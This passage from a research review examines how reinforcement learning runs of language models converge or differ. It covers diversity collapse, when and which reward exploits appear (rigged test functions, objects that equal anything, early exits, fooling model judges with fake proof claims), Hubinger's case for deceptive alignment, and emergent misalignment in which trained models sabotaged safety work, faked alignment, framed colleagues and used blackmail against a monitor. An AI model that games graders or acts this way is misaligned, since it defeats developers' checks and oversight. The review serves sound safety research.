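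Five runs are too few to support Lochab and colleagues' claim that the outcome of the uneven starts is deterministic. A token with a 55 per cent chance of winning each run would win all five runs about one time in 20. The direction of the result does fit the theory, and the experiment also tested the cause. A modified update that gave more weight to rare correct tokens kept the three shares nearly equal. A general entropy bonus preserved variety only by also raising the probability of wrong tokens.

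Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, used a larger toy policy with 300 possible responses. Two sets of 20 responses were correct, and each set represented one way of solving a problem. Each set started with about 48 per cent of the probability. In 50 runs at each group size (8, 16 and 32), the probabilities of the two sets diverged, generally further in smaller groups. With sampling noise removed, the two probabilities stayed exactly equal.

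Li and colleagues then tested whether a declining solution mode recovers. They varied the size of the second set (20, 10 or 5 responses), the group size and the strength of the KL penalty across 900 runs. In 832 of them, one mode became so rare within 1,000 steps that it was expected to appear less than once per group. Only 2.6 per cent of those modes, or about 22, rose back above that level within the next 200 updates.

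The figure of 832 reflects both drift and uneven starts. In groups of eight, the five-response mode began with only about 1.5 expected appearances, so a small drop was enough to make it rare. The low recovery rate is more informative. A mode with 0.1 expected appearances per group still turns up in about one group in ten and then gets the same advantage as any other success, but the more common mode is reinforced far more often. Lochab and colleagues call this stage irreversible. The few recoveries contradict that, and 200 updates is a short time to look for more.

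In most of Li and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty of strength 0.01 or 0.05 did not preserve the starting balance between equally rewarded responses. In theory it should have, because, as they note, the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty keeps those responses in the same ratio as in the reference model. But sampled updates moved the policy away from that optimum faster than the penalty pulled it back.

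### Does the same happen in language models?

Researchers can't list every possible response of a language model with its probability, so they infer a loss of variety from samples. Judging by those samples, the loss is milder than in the toy policies.

Li and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was right. GRPO slightly improved this measure, even though variety should help on it. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.2 to 45.4 per cent for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 59.9 to 60.2 per cent for one with 1.5 billion. When they also trained the smaller model on stored solutions that had become less probable, it reached 46.9 per cent. A model that forgets one of two methods for a problem still solves it, so the score can stay the same when methods are lost.

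Lochab and colleagues tested a modified update on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It increased the variety of equations in correct solutions, a more direct measure of the methods used, by up to 45 per cent. Given 64 attempts at each problem, models trained with it also solved up to three more of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, which is a gain of up to 10 percentage points.

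Ahmadi and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model with a version trained by ESPO, an existing method that maximizes reward. They had a language model judge which model's set of 16 answers contained more distinct approaches. Among correct solutions to programming problems, it rated the original model's set more varied on 34 per cent of problems and the trained model's on 31 per cent. When the sets included wrong answers, the figures were 44 and 14 per cent. Reward training made the model's attempts less varied overall, but had little effect on the variety of its correct solutions.

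One likely reason for the difference from the toy policies is that each prompt appears so rarely. In the 300-step runs of Deng and colleagues, a given problem appears about five times, so a method useful only for that problem gets few updates, while a feature shared by responses to all problems, such as their format, can change at every step.

### Which pretraining format wins?

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and worked solutions in up to three recognizable formats: a Python function, program code between special tags, and ordinary prose. They then applied reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, mostly with PPO, and tracked how often the model used each format. The reward depended only on the final answer, not on the format.

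One format usually took over, often within the first pass through the problems, but which one depended on the model's size and pretraining data.

| Model | Formats in pretraining | Format that took over |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three | Python function |
| 1 billion | All three | Prose |
| 150 million | Python function, 4 copies of tagged code | Python function |
| 150 million | Python function, 8 copies of tagged code | Tagged code |
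| 1 billion | Python function, 4 copies of tagged code | Tagged code |

Zhao and colleagues found that the most accurate format usually won, but neither initial accuracy nor initial frequency reliably predicted the winner. The 150-million-parameter model with four copies of the tagged code began with 62 per cent tagged code and 28 per cent Python functions, yet the Python functions won. With eight copies, the initial shares were similar, but the tagged code won even though it was less accurate at the start. In the larger model trained on all three formats, prose won despite being the rarest format and less accurate than the Python functions.

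The KL penalty affected how completely one format displaced the others. When Zhao and colleagues raised its coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, the 150-million-parameter model trained on all three formats still favoured Python functions under PPO but kept producing some prose. Under GRPO, the model still converged on Python functions at the higher coefficient.

Zhao and colleagues report no repeated seeds, so their experiments can't directly show whether reruns would agree on the winner. The closest substitute is four runs from this same model, using PPO and GRPO at both penalty settings. The Python functions led at the end of all four. If chance had picked one of three equally likely formats in each run, all four would agree only one time in 27. GRPO also had the same winner as PPO for the model with four copies of the tagged code and for the model with eight. The starting model therefore seems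 to have largely determined the winner, although these runs were not designed as repeats and differ in settings as well as random draws.

One GRPO run appeared to be settling on prose, then abruptly switched to Python functions as its accuracy dropped, and later recovered. An early lead can be reversed when responses to different prompts share parameters, even though the simple three-behaviour model makes that unlikely.

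The formats in *Echo Chamber* differed in accuracy, and therefore in average reward. The paper's results are evidence against a general claim that chance determines which behaviour survives, but they don't show what happens when two formats are equally accurate.

### From solution modes to dispositions

A disposition is a tendency that shows across many situations, including ones unlike the training tasks. Two policies might do equally good work in training and earn the same reward, one because it is disposed to help the user and the other because it is disposed to satisfy whatever check comes next. By analogy with the toy experiments, the starting balance and drift may determine which disposition the trained model ends up with. This is an inference that none of the experiments above tested.

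The analogy with the toy experiments is also imperfect, because a disposition probably appears in both successes and failures. In the experiments, the failures were a separate set of responses, and the more common correct behaviour gained at their expense. If 60 per cent of successes and 60 per cent of failures show the same disposition, the reinforcement and the penalties cancel on average. The more common disposition then has no systematic advantage, and its share changes only through random drift.

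Drift alone may have little effect on dispositions so widely shared. Suppose two dispositions start equally likely, each with its own score, and each step uses n episodes. After T steps at learning rate η, the standard deviation of their log-ratio is about η√(T/n). With a learning rate of 0.1 and one group of eight episodes per step, about two thirds of 300-step runs would end with a split between 35:65 and 65:35. With 16 groups of 16, the range narrows to between 47:53 and 53:47. The learning rate is arbitrary, so the comparison between the two batch sizes is more informative than either range.

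Rewards also have to be very nearly equal for drift to matter. When about half of all episodes succeed, a difference in success rate of roughly 1/√N shifts the balance as much as drift does over a run of N episodes, whatever the learning rate. For 76,800 episodes, that is about 0.4 percentage points. A disposition to check work slightly more often could easily raise the success rate by more than this, and the reward would then favour that disposition even though no developer intended it.

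The main weakness of the inference is that the experiments concern tokens and solution modes, which are distinct options that a researcher can count. A motive may leave no countable trace in a training episode, and it may not exist in the model as a separate option with its own score. A motive also shares parameters with skills that the reward improves. GRPO reinforces everything in a successful response, so a disposition that happened to accompany the first successes on hard problems could spread with them, even if it contributed nothing to the result.

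## Do repeated runs find the same reward exploits, and can this be predicted?

Deng and colleagues trained their two Qwen models 325 times under 33 recipes, using about 9,000 A100 GPU-hours. They ran eight of the recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model with ten seeds each. In those eight, the loophole is in how the code is tested. The prompt names a function, run_tests(), that will evaluate the policy's solution, but doesn't show the function itself. If the policy writes its own run_tests(), the grader runs it, and code that passes it earns full reward.

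Onset in this study is the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses are exploits. A response with both a rigged test and a correct solution counts as an exploit, because rigging the test shows an attempt to exploit even when it wasn't needed.

### How much does onset vary within one recipe?

Each recipe fixes the order of the prompts, so its ten runs differ only through other randomness, such as token sampling and the starting values of the low-rank adapters. Deng and colleagues show the individual onsets only in plots, but one of their tests measures the spread numerically. They split each recipe's ten runs randomly into two halves, compared the median onsets of the halves, and repeated this 100 times. The table also gives the error of their simulator, SimHack, which predicts onset without training the model.

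| Recipe | Average gap between the two halves | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order 1 | 17% | 13% |
| Random order 2 | 28% | 14% |
| Exploit-prone prompts first | 27% | 8% |
| Exploit-prone prompts last | 45% | 18% |
| Easy prompts first | 9% | 10% |
| 32 responses per prompt | 40% | 19% |
| 64 responses per prompt | 22% | 8% |
| Average | 23.5% | 11.3% |

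Single runs vary more than medians of five. If the onsets roughly follow a bell curve, these gaps imply a standard deviation of 15 to 75 per cent of the typical onset, excluding the recipe with the lower learning rate. The simple two-behaviour model gave about 40 per cent (180 steps on an average of 440), near the middle of that range. The estimates for individual recipes are rough because each recipe had only ten runs.

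The zeros in the first row probably mean that none of those ten runs reached onset. Deng and colleagues don't say so, but they record the last training step as the onset of any run that never reaches it, so ten such runs would have identical values. The 20th percentiles of the two halves also matched exactly, which would be unlikely if even one run had reached onset. This recipe's learning rate was less than half that of the other seven. Some runs of the other recipes may also have stayed below the threshold, since the published averages would not show this.

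### How the simulator works

A simulation has five steps:

1. Sample the starting policy many times on every prompt to estimate how often it gives a correct response, an exploit or anything else.
2. Take the prompts that the recipe schedules for the next training step, and draw a group of outcomes for each one from its current probabilities.
3. Give each outcome its reward and calculate its advantage within the group, as GRPO does.
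4. Shift the log-odds of correct responses and exploits on every prompt, including prompts that did not come up in this step.
5. Return to step 2 until the run is over. Then repeat the whole run, 100 times in all, to get a distribution of onsets.

The simulator has to learn step 4 from real runs. It gives every prompt two sets of numbers, one for how strongly outcomes on that prompt affect other prompts and one for how strongly the prompt responds to them. If Δ_i is the total shift in log-odds on prompt i so far, the next change is based on

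g_i = A_i × Δ_i + b_i

The term b_i adds a direct push, and A_i strengthens or weakens the shift that has already built up. Both depend on the outcomes drawn in that step, weighted by their advantages. The simulator then smooths g_i over recent steps and scales it by the learning rate. Deng and colleagues fitted the learned parameters to maximize the probability of the outcomes of ten real runs.

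Those ten runs used the 0.6-billion-parameter model and a single prompt order. From these runs, SimHack predicted the median onset of the eight recipes for the larger model with an average error of 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent when estimating from five real runs of the recipe itself. It also ranked the recipes more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

This comparison makes the five real runs look like worse predictors than they are. Both halves come from the same ten runs, so when the early runs fall into one half, the late ones fall into the other. If the comparison used means instead of medians, the mean of one half would always be exactly twice as far from the mean of the other half as the mean of all ten runs is. A forecast that named the middle of the ten runs should therefore have about half the error of the five-run estimate. SimHack did about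 that well without data from any of the ten runs, which is impressive, although all eight recipes used the same pool of problems.

SimHack did less well at predicting early onsets, which matter more to a developer who wants to know how long training is safe. Its average loss for the 20th percentile of onset was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for five real runs, but for the recipe with 32 responses per prompt, its loss was nearly four times that of the real runs.

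The ten small reference runs used about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. Step 1 also takes compute. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, or about a million responses, which is as many as thirteen 300-step training runs generate. A developer who compares many recipes needs to do this sampling only once per starting policy.

For a given recipe, the simulator's runs differ only in the outcomes drawn in step 2, because it has no rounding errors or random initial weights. Its onset distributions still broadly resemble the real ones, though not in every setting, so chance differences in the outcomes drawn may be enough to explain most of the variation between real runs.

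### Changing the order of the prompts

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to look for prompt orders that delay exploitation. They designed several orders by hand and trained real models on four that the simulator predicted would work well. Onset came 96.6 per cent later on average than with four ordinary orders (random, exploit-prone prompts first, exploit-prone prompts last, and easy prompts first). Before onset, the share of correct responses without exploits was 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms.

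The two sets of orders contained the same problems, so the delay came from the order alone. The experiment doesn't show how much the simulator contributed to the delay, because Deng and colleagues didn't train on any hand-designed orders that the simulator had rejected. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.79.

The exploit appeared earlier when training started with easy prompts than with many other prompt orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard prompts until late in training, where few correct responses compete with the exploit. This fits the theoretical result that exploits spread fastest on prompts the policy rarely solves without exploiting the reward.

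SimHack also anticipated the earlier onset with larger groups, although it had learned only from groups of 16.

All these results concern the timing of one broad kind of exploit, rigging the test. When a grader has several unrelated flaws, repeated runs could also differ in which flaw they exploit first.

### Predicting which exploit comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied graders with many flaws. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using another language model as a judge to compare its answers with reference answers. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, and one of theirs accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63 per cent of problems and "Thought process:" on 61 per cent.

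Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured two quantities for each of 14 such patterns: the policy's propensity to produce it, from 4,000 sampled responses, and the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepted it. The product of these two quantities is the pattern's exposure. Multiplying exposure by the 256 episodes in each training step gives the expected number of rewarded instances per step at the start of the run.

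The patterns were too rare in the original policy for this test: only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted all 14 by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, about a quarter of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples.

One study ran GRPO for 300 steps in 36 main runs with seven judges. A pattern reached onset when its share of accepted wrong answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to reach onset was the one with the highest exposure, which is the model's propensity to produce the pattern multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate for it. Acceptance rate alone identified the first pattern in six runs, and propensity alone in two. In five runs, the first pattern ranked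 highest on exposure but not on either of its two factors.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Across the 12 runs, onset time was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure (fitted exponent −1.03), so a pattern with twice the exposure took about half as long. Each winning pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before onset. Both the p² growth law and a rule that exploitation starts after a roughly fixed number of rewards would produce this scaling. Given the scatter around the fit, about two thirds of runs with the same exposure would fall within a factor of 1.5 of the predicted onset.

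Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In four of them, a rule rejected one pattern outright, as if a developer had fixed that flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these four runs. In the fourth, it wrongly predicted a pattern that the judge accepted 30 per cent of the time. The judge accepted 26 per cent of the policy's responses overall, so producing the pattern brought almost no advantage. The other six runs used only two planted patterns, and exposure predicted the first exploit correctly in all six.

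### Seeds that change more than chance

In the main runs, Lyu and colleagues rotated the planted amounts between the three seeds, so that a pattern making up 4 per cent of the fine-tuning examples under one seed made up 0.3 or 1.2 per cent under the others. This was a sensible way to test whether propensity causes exploitation, but the seeds therefore differ in their starting policies as well as in their random draws, so the runs do not measure seed variance in the usual sense.

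With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the judge on hard problems, the policy exploited the judge under only one of three seeds. That seed was also the only one to give any pattern an exposure above 1.92 rewarded instances per step, the lowest level at which exploitation occurred in any main run. The planted amounts can therefore account for the difference between seeds, which might otherwise look like luck.

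The 12 successes are also less independent than they appear, because each of the 12 runs started from one of three fine-tuned policies. The runs therefore tested three sets of propensities against different judges.

The six runs with two planted patterns are closer to real repeats. They cover three settings, each run with two seeds and the same planted amounts. However, the seed also determined which fine-tuning examples were used and in what order. In the table, "authority claim" means that a response cites advanced analysis to support its own answer, and "proof claim" means that it says some theorems prove the answer correct.

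| Planted patterns | First exploit and onset, seed 0 | First exploit and onset, seed 1 | Later exploit, seed 0 | Later exploit, seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority claim (2%), proof claim (1%) | Authority claim, step 60 | Authority claim, step 50 | None | Proof claim, step 70 |
| "{" (2%), "Thought process:" (1%) | "{", step 40 | "{", step 40 | "Thought process:", step 50 | "Thought process:", step 170 |
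| Fake system notice (2%), proof claim (1.8%) | Proof claim, step 60 | Proof claim, step 50 | None | None |

In every setting, both seeds produced the same first exploit, and their onsets differed by at most ten steps, the interval between evaluations. Deng and colleagues found much more variation in most of their recipes. One likely reason for the difference is that the leading patterns here began with three to five rewarded instances per step. When a policy receives hundreds of rewards before onset, random differences between runs largely average out.

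All six onsets fell inside the predicted window, but they came early, at 62 to 73 per cent of the step predicted by the rule fitted to the main runs. The winning exploits spread faster in these runs than in the main runs, so the timing depends on more than starting exposure.

### The first exploit may not be the last

The seeds differed more in what happened after the first onset. When the two exploits were authority claims and proof claims, authority claims came first under both seeds. Under seed 0, authority claims persisted and proof claims disappeared from the outputs. Under seed 1, proof claims reached onset 20 steps later and had replaced authority claims by step 300.

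The starting exposures can't explain this difference, because proof claims started higher under seed 0 (1.35), where they died out, than under seed 1 (0.89), where they took over. Chance during training could plausibly explain it, but a single pair of runs can't establish that. In the setting with "{" and "Thought process:", the same takeover occurred under both seeds, but it took 10 steps under one and 130 under the other.

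Takeovers happen because GRPO scores each response against the average for its group. At the start, the judge accepted about a fifth of the policy's outputs, so any pattern it accepted more often than that tended to become more common. The judge accepted 61 per cent of authority claims. Once these claims filled most groups, the average acceptance rate approached 61 per cent, and only a pattern with a higher rate could still spread. Proof claims, which the judge accepted 90 per cent of the time, could do so if the policy still produced them.

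A better exploit can take over only if it survives long enough, which is the lock-in problem again. Lyu and colleagues found later exploits in six of their runs, and in all six the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first. Exposure measured before training therefore predicts the first exploit well but the final one poorly. A developer who stops training at the first exploit could find the same one under both seeds, even if longer runs would have ended with different ones.

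### Rare exploits and difficult tasks

In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power and training tools, tested rare exploits without planting them. Its researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps to write a story about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using a certain word, a different one in each run. Onset here is the step at which half of the stories contained the word.

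| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (48% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect's results support the conclusion that a frequency of about one in 600 does not protect against an exploit over 100 steps. They do not support its broader conclusion that rarity delays an exploit but never makes it safe, because a word a thousand times rarer would probably never have appeared in the roughly 12,800 responses of such a run.

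The company also reports that the relationship between frequency and onset flattens below 1 per cent, but the data are too limited to support this. All six percentages are multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from 640 sampled stories, in which "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. These counts are too small to show which of the three words was rarest. The report gives one run per word, and words also differ in how easily they fit a forest story. Training for "Tuesday" changed the whole style of the stories, with the share containing "iron" rising by 20 percentage points, whereas training for "copper" changed little else.

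In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded the word "silver" and varied the difficulty of the visible task, which was to follow a set of writing rules. Onset came at step 38 when the policy had to satisfy every rule to earn any visible reward, which it almost never did. Onset came at step 47 when the only rule was one the policy already satisfied every time, and at step 77 with seven rules and partial credit. According to the company, the hidden reward has most influence when the visible one can't improve, because the task is either already solved or out of reach.

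Lyu and colleagues seem to contradict half of this, since they found exploitation only on hard problems. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether they used the hard or the easy problem set. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard set, and the reverse never happened.

The difference probably comes from how the rewards combine. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a correct answer and an accepted exploit earn the same reward, so the exploit adds little on tasks the policy already solves. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the hidden reward is added to the visible one. When every response satisfies the rules, only the word "silver" makes their rewards differ, so it determines every advantage. Easy tasks can therefore protect against exploits that replace honest work, but not against exploits that add to it.

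The size of Prime Intellect's differences is uncertain without repeated seeds. If onset varies between runs as much as it did for Deng and colleagues, onsets at steps 47 and 77 could easily come from the same distribution.

### Cheating examples before reinforcement learning

Lyu and colleagues planted their patterns deliberately, but developers can plant exploits by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they combine numbers to reach a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file and can rewrite both, so it can either solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the target or making the test accept any answer.

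Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters directly with reinforcement learning, and two of them learned to cheat. For the models that hadn't, they added a common step before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, of which about 1.2 per cent (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating.

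After this fine-tuning the models still almost never cheated, but during reinforcement learning two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 per cent. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples, a small share of the fine-tuning data, and repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero. Llama-3.1-8B, however, hardly cheated even after the same fine-tuning with the cheating examples included.

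The share of cheating examples in the data also affected when models began to cheat. In a test with 2,000 examples, three smaller models began latest when 5 per cent were cheating examples, compared with 10 or 20 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80 per cent in all three cases, but the two Qwen models levelled off at lower rates with 5 per cent than with 10 or 20.

The data may also have determined which exploit the models learned. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target in every exploit and never rewrote the test. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the fine-tuning examples taught a specific method as well as a tendency to cheat. The two models also differ in size, so training one model both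 ways would be a firmer test.

Khalifa and colleagues report no repeat runs with different seeds. Two of the eight models cheated without fine-tuning, but some of the other six might have cheated in another run, so that count may not hold across runs.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, found exploits much harder to elicit. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws. EleutherAI suspects that, in this model family, a tendency to exploit one problem doesn't carry over well to other problems.

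The design of the task probably contributed. It had 26 kinds of exploit, so one that worked on a given problem may not have worked on most others, whereas Deng and colleagues' Qwen 3 models could use much the same exploit on every problem they were given.

### Warning signs during a run

Measurements before training can't account for chance events during training, but a developer can also watch for signs of exploits during the run. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for such signs in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, which they trained on programming problems that allowed three kinds of exploit: returning an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the program before the tests can fail, and changing the test configuration.

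At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other language models scored the answers. The warning score is the share of cheating solutions for which all three answers showed clear understanding.

They defined onset as a hacking rate of at least 25 per cent at two consecutive evaluations. Onset occurred around step 164, about 40 steps after the warning score passed 0.35, around step 124. They present 0.35 as a descriptive threshold, not one fixed in advance. Among checkpoints with hacking rates below 5 per cent, those with high warning scores reached a hacking rate of 37 per cent within 20 steps, compared with 5 per cent for those with low scores.

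These figures don't yet show that the score can identify which runs are more prone to hacking. Both the score and the hacking rate rise during training, so the step number alone might predict hacking nearly as well. A stronger test would compare runs with different seeds at the same step and check whether those with higher scores reach the onset of hacking sooner.

Beigi and colleagues also changed the grader partway through training. They continued training from one checkpoint, at about step 180, in several branches, and in three of these they fixed two of the grader's three flaws. In each of those three branches, the exploit that still worked came to account for 85 to 91 per cent of all hacking. The reward therefore determined which exploit the policy used, even though every branch started with the same training history.

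In another branch, they rewarded only correct solutions for 80 steps, and the hacking rate fell from 40 to 3 per cent. When they restored the flawed grader, the rate passed 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. Two policies that hack equally rarely can therefore differ greatly in how soon they would return to hacking, depending on what training reinforced earlier. The extra training also improved other skills, which could explain some of the difference.

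### Does chance decide the timing or the exploit?

The experiments support two compatible claims: chance can considerably change when a run starts exploiting the reward, and the starting policy and grader largely determine which exploit comes first. The evidence for the first claim comes mainly from Deng and colleagues, whose runs had one kind of exploit to find. The evidence for the second comes mainly from Lyu and colleagues, who planted the exploits. Planting exploits makes it easier to predict which one comes first.

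Suppose a policy initially earns rewards from exploit A twice as often as from exploit B. If the first exploit to earn a reward took over, that would be A in two-thirds of runs. If an exploit had to be the first to earn ten rewards, A would take over in about 94 per cent of runs, and with a threshold of a hundred rewards, in practically all of them. This calculation ignores that each success with an exploit raises the chance of another, which gives early luck more weight.

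In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the winning exploits had been rewarded hundreds of times by the time exploitation began, so the exploit with the higher exposure had plenty of time to pull ahead. Without planting, the policy would have produced fewer than ten instances across all 14 patterns in a 300-step run, if the rates had stayed constant. None of the three unplanted control runs led to exploitation. If one had, a handful of early samples would have determined which pattern the policy exploited, and a rerun could well have found another.

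When an exploit is already common in the starting policy or has been planted, there is no long and variable wait for a first success. Chance then affects onset only through later fluctuations, which partly cancel. This fits the difference between the near-identical onsets in Lyu and colleagues' paired runs and the wide spread in Deng and colleagues' recipes, though the two studies also differ in tasks, models and definitions of onset.

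The claim that the recipe determines which exploit a run finds first is largely untested for rare exploits that weren't planted. A direct test would repeat one recipe many times with several such exploits available and count how often each came first. Larger models and longer runs could make repeated runs more or less likely to find the same exploits. With more episodes, every run is more likely to sample a given exploit, but a more capable policy may also be able to find many more rare exploits. The main results here come from open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and it isn't known how well they apply to frontier systems.

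## Do broader dispositions differ between runs?

Two runs that learn the same exploit could still produce models that behave differently outside training. One might cheat only on programming tests, while the other also deceives users or resists oversight. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk by Evan Hubinger, describes two views of training that lead to opposite predictions about how often such differences arise.

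Runs of the same setup can produce very different models if path dependence is high, because what a model learns early affects what it can easily learn later. If path dependence is low, runs converge on essentially the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data, regardless of what happens early in training.

Hubinger found evidence for both. For high path dependence, he cited repeated fine-tunings that generalise differently and reinforcement learning setups that succeed in one run and fail in another. For low path dependence, he cited grokking, in which a small network trained on arithmetic fails to generalise for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. He also cited work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the data would. He leaned slightly towards low path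 dependence and regarded high and low path dependence as ends of a continuum.

### Two routes to deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it has worked out that doing so will help it pursue some other goal later. It behaves the same in training as a model that really has the intended goal, so both get the same reward. Hubinger therefore asked which of the two models training was more likely to produce, and he needed separate arguments for high and low path dependence.

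If path dependence is high, the kind of model that training produces depends partly on how easy it is to reach. Hubinger assumed that every model starts with rough stand-ins for the intended goal, such as "move right" in a game where the goal is to get a coin that is always at the right-hand edge. Training can produce an aligned model by correcting these stand-ins until they are perfect, or by replacing them with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what its developers want. Both routes take many corrections, each of which improves performance only a little.

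The deceptive route needs just one short change: a proxy goal becomes a long-term goal. A model that understands training and has any long-term goal has a reason to perform well, so its score rises at once. After that, training puts no pressure on the goal to change.

With low path dependence, the route training takes doesn't matter, but the simplicity of the final model does. An aligned model must contain the intended goal, or something that reliably points to it, and this may take a lot of information to specify. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a simple one, so a preference for simple solutions favours deception. A preference for fast solutions would favour alignment, because a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning before it acts. But Hubinger expected this to help little, since developers build larger models so that they can do more computation.

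Hubinger concluded that deception is the likely result whether path dependence is high or low. If it is high, the final goal is whatever stand-in goal the model happened to have when it became deceptive, so ten deceptive runs could end with ten different goals. With low path dependence, all ten would tend to have the same simple goal. Both arguments assume training good enough to expose every visible mistake, and he called the talk a simplified story. The experiments below test only whether measured behaviour outside training differs from run to run.

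### Equal scores but different generalisation

Hubinger's example of fine-tunings that generalise differently came from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019). They fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, 100 times on the same pairs of sentences to judge whether one sentence implies the other. The runs differed only in the initial weights of a new output layer and the random batching of the data. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on held-out pairs of the same kind.

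McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences designed to expose those that rely only on shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these subject-object swaps ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent. A model that scored zero labelled every swapped sentence as implied, yet its ordinary test score was practically the same as the best model's.

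McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well and that the network has little built-in preference among them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues found that the models that used syntax and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. This is consistent with high path dependence, since small random differences led the runs to different basins.

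The BERT experiment shows that models with similar training scores can generalise very differently, but not how often this happens in reinforcement learning on current models, where the sources of randomness are different.

### Misalignment after reward hacking

Emergent misalignment is the closest thing to a disposition that researchers have measured in repeated reinforcement learning runs. It occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it can follow from reward hacking. After their models learned to cheat on Anthropic's own programming tasks, they also sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned.

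In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute reproduced the experiment with the open models Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). In one version, they first fine-tuned each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described three ways to cheat. They then trained it on difficult programming problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, without mentioning the cheats in the prompt. They ran this RL training twice for each model, with different seeds but from the same fine-tuned version.

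All four Olmo runs learned to hack and all four GPT-OSS runs failed to. The table shows how often the Olmo models gave misaligned responses on four tests.

| Run | Frame colleague | Monitor disruption | Questions about alignment | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B, seed 1 | 65% | 4% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Olmo-7B, seed 2 | 39% | 10% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Olmo-32B, seed 1 | 25% | 9% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
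| Olmo-32B, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

In the "frame colleague" test, the model works as a trading assistant and learns from emails that the firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager breaks the rules. The test checks whether the model invents a violation. In the "monitor disruption" test, the model learns that its operators will soon introduce a system that can detect misalignment, and it has information it could use as blackmail to prevent this.

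Golechha and colleagues don't state how many samples each rate is based on. The rates for these two tests are all whole percentages, which fits 100 samples per run. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used that number for its own versions of both tests.

With 100 samples per run, two equally misaligned models would differ by 26 points or more only about once in 4,000 comparisons, so the 26-point gap between the Olmo-7B runs is not evaluation noise. The ten-point gap between the Olmo-32B runs would arise by chance about once in 13 comparisons, which is too often to rule out noise. With 200 samples per run, the same gap would arise by chance about once in 80 comparisons. Neither of the six-point gaps on monitor disruption clearly exceeds noise at 100 samples.

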